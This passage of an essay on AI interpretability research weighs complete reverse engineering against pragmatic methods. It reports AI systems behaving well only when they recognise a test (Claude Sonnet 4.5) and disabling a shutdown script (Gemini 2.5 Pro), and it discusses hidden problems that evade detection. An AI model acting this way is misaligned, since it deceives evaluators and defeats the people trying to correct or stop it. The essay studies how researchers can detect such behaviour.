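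How much this matters depends on how much of the explanation still applies to the next version. As with a second vision network, let $C$ be the weeks it takes to explain something from scratch, $c$ the weeks it takes to check a known explanation, and $r$ the share of the work that carries over. Researchers can finish before the next release, $T$ weeks later, if

$$
(1-r)\,C+r\,c<T,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r>\frac{C-T}{C-c}.
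$$

If it takes 52 weeks to explain an ability and 3 weeks to check it, and releases are 20 weeks apart, $r$ has to be more than 32/49, or about 65%, for researchers to keep up. If less carries over, they fall further behind with each version. A higher $r$ leaves them time to study something new.

Nobody has measured $r$ for successive language models. Some small vision circuits recur in several networks, and the July 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced its key results on two related models. This suggests that methods and broad findings can carry over to a new version, but it doesn't show that a detailed circuit will. A change of architecture could also make much of the old work useless.

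The timing also depends on who does the research. Developers can study a model before they release it, so the argument from replacement is strongest for outside researchers.

### How vision and language differ

InceptionV1 was an easier target than a language model in several ways. A person can look at a picture of a neuron's preferred pattern and see at once that it's a curve. The best-explained circuits are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace them back to the input. Early vision also has rotational symmetry, which has no obvious equivalent in text.

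Superposition probably makes the difference larger. Olah said in his talk that the early layers of vision models were his best example of a network with very little superposition. He thinks language models have much more, partly because their features are rarer and so interfere with each other less often. A photograph can contain many vertical edges, but he guessed that his own name might appear once in a hundred million or a billion tokens of text.

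Rare features are also harder to study. If a feature appears once in every 100 million tokens, researchers need about 10 billion tokens to see it 100 times. They could easily miss it in a smaller sample, and their autoencoder might never learn it. Olah adds that a language model has a much wider range of concepts worth storing than an ImageNet classifier does, which also encourages superposition.

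In other ways, text is easier to work with. People can read the passages that activate a feature, and Olah describes editing a sentence and watching a neuron's activation change immediately. Changing one word in a sentence is much simpler than changing one property of a photograph. Olah didn't find interpretable language neurons significantly harder to recognise than visual ones, although reading the examples may take a little longer.

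Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which InceptionV1 could not do. The written reasoning may not match the model's internal computation, but it can suggest what to test.

Text makes it easier to experiment on a feature once someone has isolated it, but language models have far more features to isolate than InceptionV1, and a complicated computation may connect them. InceptionV1 is therefore probably a better guide to how researchers can test a small explanation than to how long a complete explanation of a language model would take.

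### When a complete explanation would be necessary

In his talk, Olah gives a reason to understand every feature. Ideally, a safety researcher could say that a model won't deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation it could encounter. Testing can't establish this, because nobody can try every situation. Olah's best guess is that researchers would need to show that the model has no features that could take part in deliberately causing the harm. He calls this ambitious and "kind of crazy", but uses it as a long-term aim.

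Showing that a model lacks a particular feature requires finding nearly all the features it has. If a model has a billion features and researchers have found 12 million, a dangerous feature has a 1.2% chance of being among them, assuming all features are equally easy to find. Autoencoders seem to find common features first, so the chance could be even lower for a feature that is active only in rare situations.

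Understanding 95% of a model might not be enough, because the remaining 5% could contain what matters. Suppose researchers rebuilt only the part they understood, and it performed almost as well as the whole model. The original could still be unsafe, because behaviour that appears once in a million conversations hardly affects average performance.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that several less ambitious outcomes would still help. Researchers might understand only one part of a model, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative. He compared this to a doctor treating a heart problem, who doesn't need to analyse the foot. If even that failed, researchers might catch dangerous models some of the time and give their developers another chance. They might also learn how common such problems are as models become more powerful.

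An imperfect test can reduce the risk considerably. Suppose a fraction $b$ of newly trained models has a serious problem, the test catches a fraction $p$ of those, and the developer trains a new model whenever it finds one. The share of released models with the problem is then

$$
\frac{b(1-p)}{1-bp}.
$$

If 20% of models have the problem and the test catches half of them, about 11% of released models will still have it. But this assumes each new attempt is independent. A developer who adjusts training until the test stops finding anything could end up with a model that still has the problem in a form that is harder to detect, which would lower $p$ without anyone noticing.

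Amodei's essay describes a goal between a complete explanation and an occasional warning. He wants a "brain scan" that is very likely to identify a wide range of problems, including deception and attempts to gain power. He describes an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a problem into a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is promising, but the teams knew there was a problem to find.

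The essay describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei shares the pessimist's worry about time, but he considers partial understanding useful because each advance makes problems easier to diagnose.

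### Google DeepMind's turn to narrower questions

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from full reverse engineering in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach and that useful results so far have come from very incomplete understanding. The team proposes choosing a safety problem and measuring progress on a "proxy task" that researchers can test on current models and that tracks the larger goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presents the change as a way to check research against objective results.

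The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction $v$ in the model's activations that was related to being tested, and subtracted it:

$$
x'=x-\alpha v,
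$$

where $x$ is an activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The researchers had corrected a misleading safety test without explaining how most of the model works. The correction was only partial, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate the model would show if it never suspected a test.

Features from sparse autoencoders didn't do better than this simpler method. The DeepMind team, which had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, had predicted that a classifier built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things researchers weren't looking for, but prefers purpose-built data when the question is already clear.

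Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers first read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it had been told both to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They needed a few prompts to explain this one behaviour, although a different model might resist shutdown for a different reason.

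These cases are good evidence that partial understanding is useful, but weaker evidence that it is enough. In both, researchers already had a suspicious result to investigate, a test score that was too good in one and a disabled script in the other. Partial methods may do much worse when nothing looks wrong, which is the situation Olah's complete explanation is meant to cover.

### Critics of both approaches

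Some critics doubt the whole project of explaining networks from their parts. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a colleague he respected had once called all interpretability research "bullshit". He responded in part by studying circuits small enough that claims about them come down to basic mathematics and logic. He compared these circuits to axioms, which mathematicians rarely mention in everyday work but can use to check an argument. The curve circuit shows that some parts of a network can be understood, but critics can still object that those parts are too small to matter.

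*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputes the proposed benefits of interpretability research. It began as a critique of a published list of those benefits, and its author admits overstating some claims to provoke discussion. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the best reply to a sweeping version of this criticism, because it changed what a developer knew about a model before release.

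A related complaint is that interpretability has contributed little to progress in AI. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls this unfair in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of looking inside networks to find what was then the best ImageNet classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models. Partial understanding can therefore improve a model, but proving a model safe is a different task.

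DeepMind's narrower approach has critics too, including people who want to understand more. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, which could substantially reduce risk. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and wants some researchers to continue it, but thinks the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it.

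Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really happening, and that researchers are still finding simpler circuits that more faithfully match what a network does. He cites his team's work on networks with sparse circuits. If that work succeeds, researchers might be able to train models that take less work to understand, as *Zoom In* suggested in 2020. That wouldn't necessarily help with a model that someone else had already trained in the usual way.

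*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who compete on practical tasks will stop trying to understand models. Their methods take more work than testing a model from outside, but reviewers judge both by the same results, so only the work that beats the simpler methods survives. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself measure understanding. For example, a researcher can use an explanation to predict something new and test it, or try to discover a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. This answer is fair as long as researchers keep choosing such tasks when there are easier ways to get a good score.

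How much of a model someone needs to understand therefore depends on the claim they want to make. A developer may need only a few experiments to explain an odd test result, but guaranteeing that a model has no hidden problems requires far more coverage than anyone has achieved, even for InceptionV1. Most decisions about releasing a model probably fall in between, and nobody has established how much coverage they require.

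### A single case that researchers picked because it worked

InceptionV1 is only one network, so its history can't show how much the time needed to understand a network varies. Researchers chose it partly because its neurons looked unusually meaningful. Within it, they gave the most attention to curve detectors, which they could test with curves they drew and rotated, and whose connections they could trace back to the pixels. A randomly chosen family of neurons in a randomly chosen network would probably have taken longer to explain, or never been explained.

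Before he settled on studying neurons and their connections, Olah tried to describe networks through topology, the mathematics of shapes under stretching and bending, but this worked only for very simple systems. He also tried compressing the networks' activations into fewer dimensions, without much success. Measuring only the time from choosing the right method to publishing a result leaves out these failed attempts, as well as other people's attempts that never led to a paper.

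This selection makes the precedent look too encouraging, while the years when nobody worked on InceptionV1 make it look too discouraging. We don't know which effect is larger. To find out, researchers could choose several networks at random before looking inside them, give each to a team of the same size for the same length of time, and publish the failures along with the successes.
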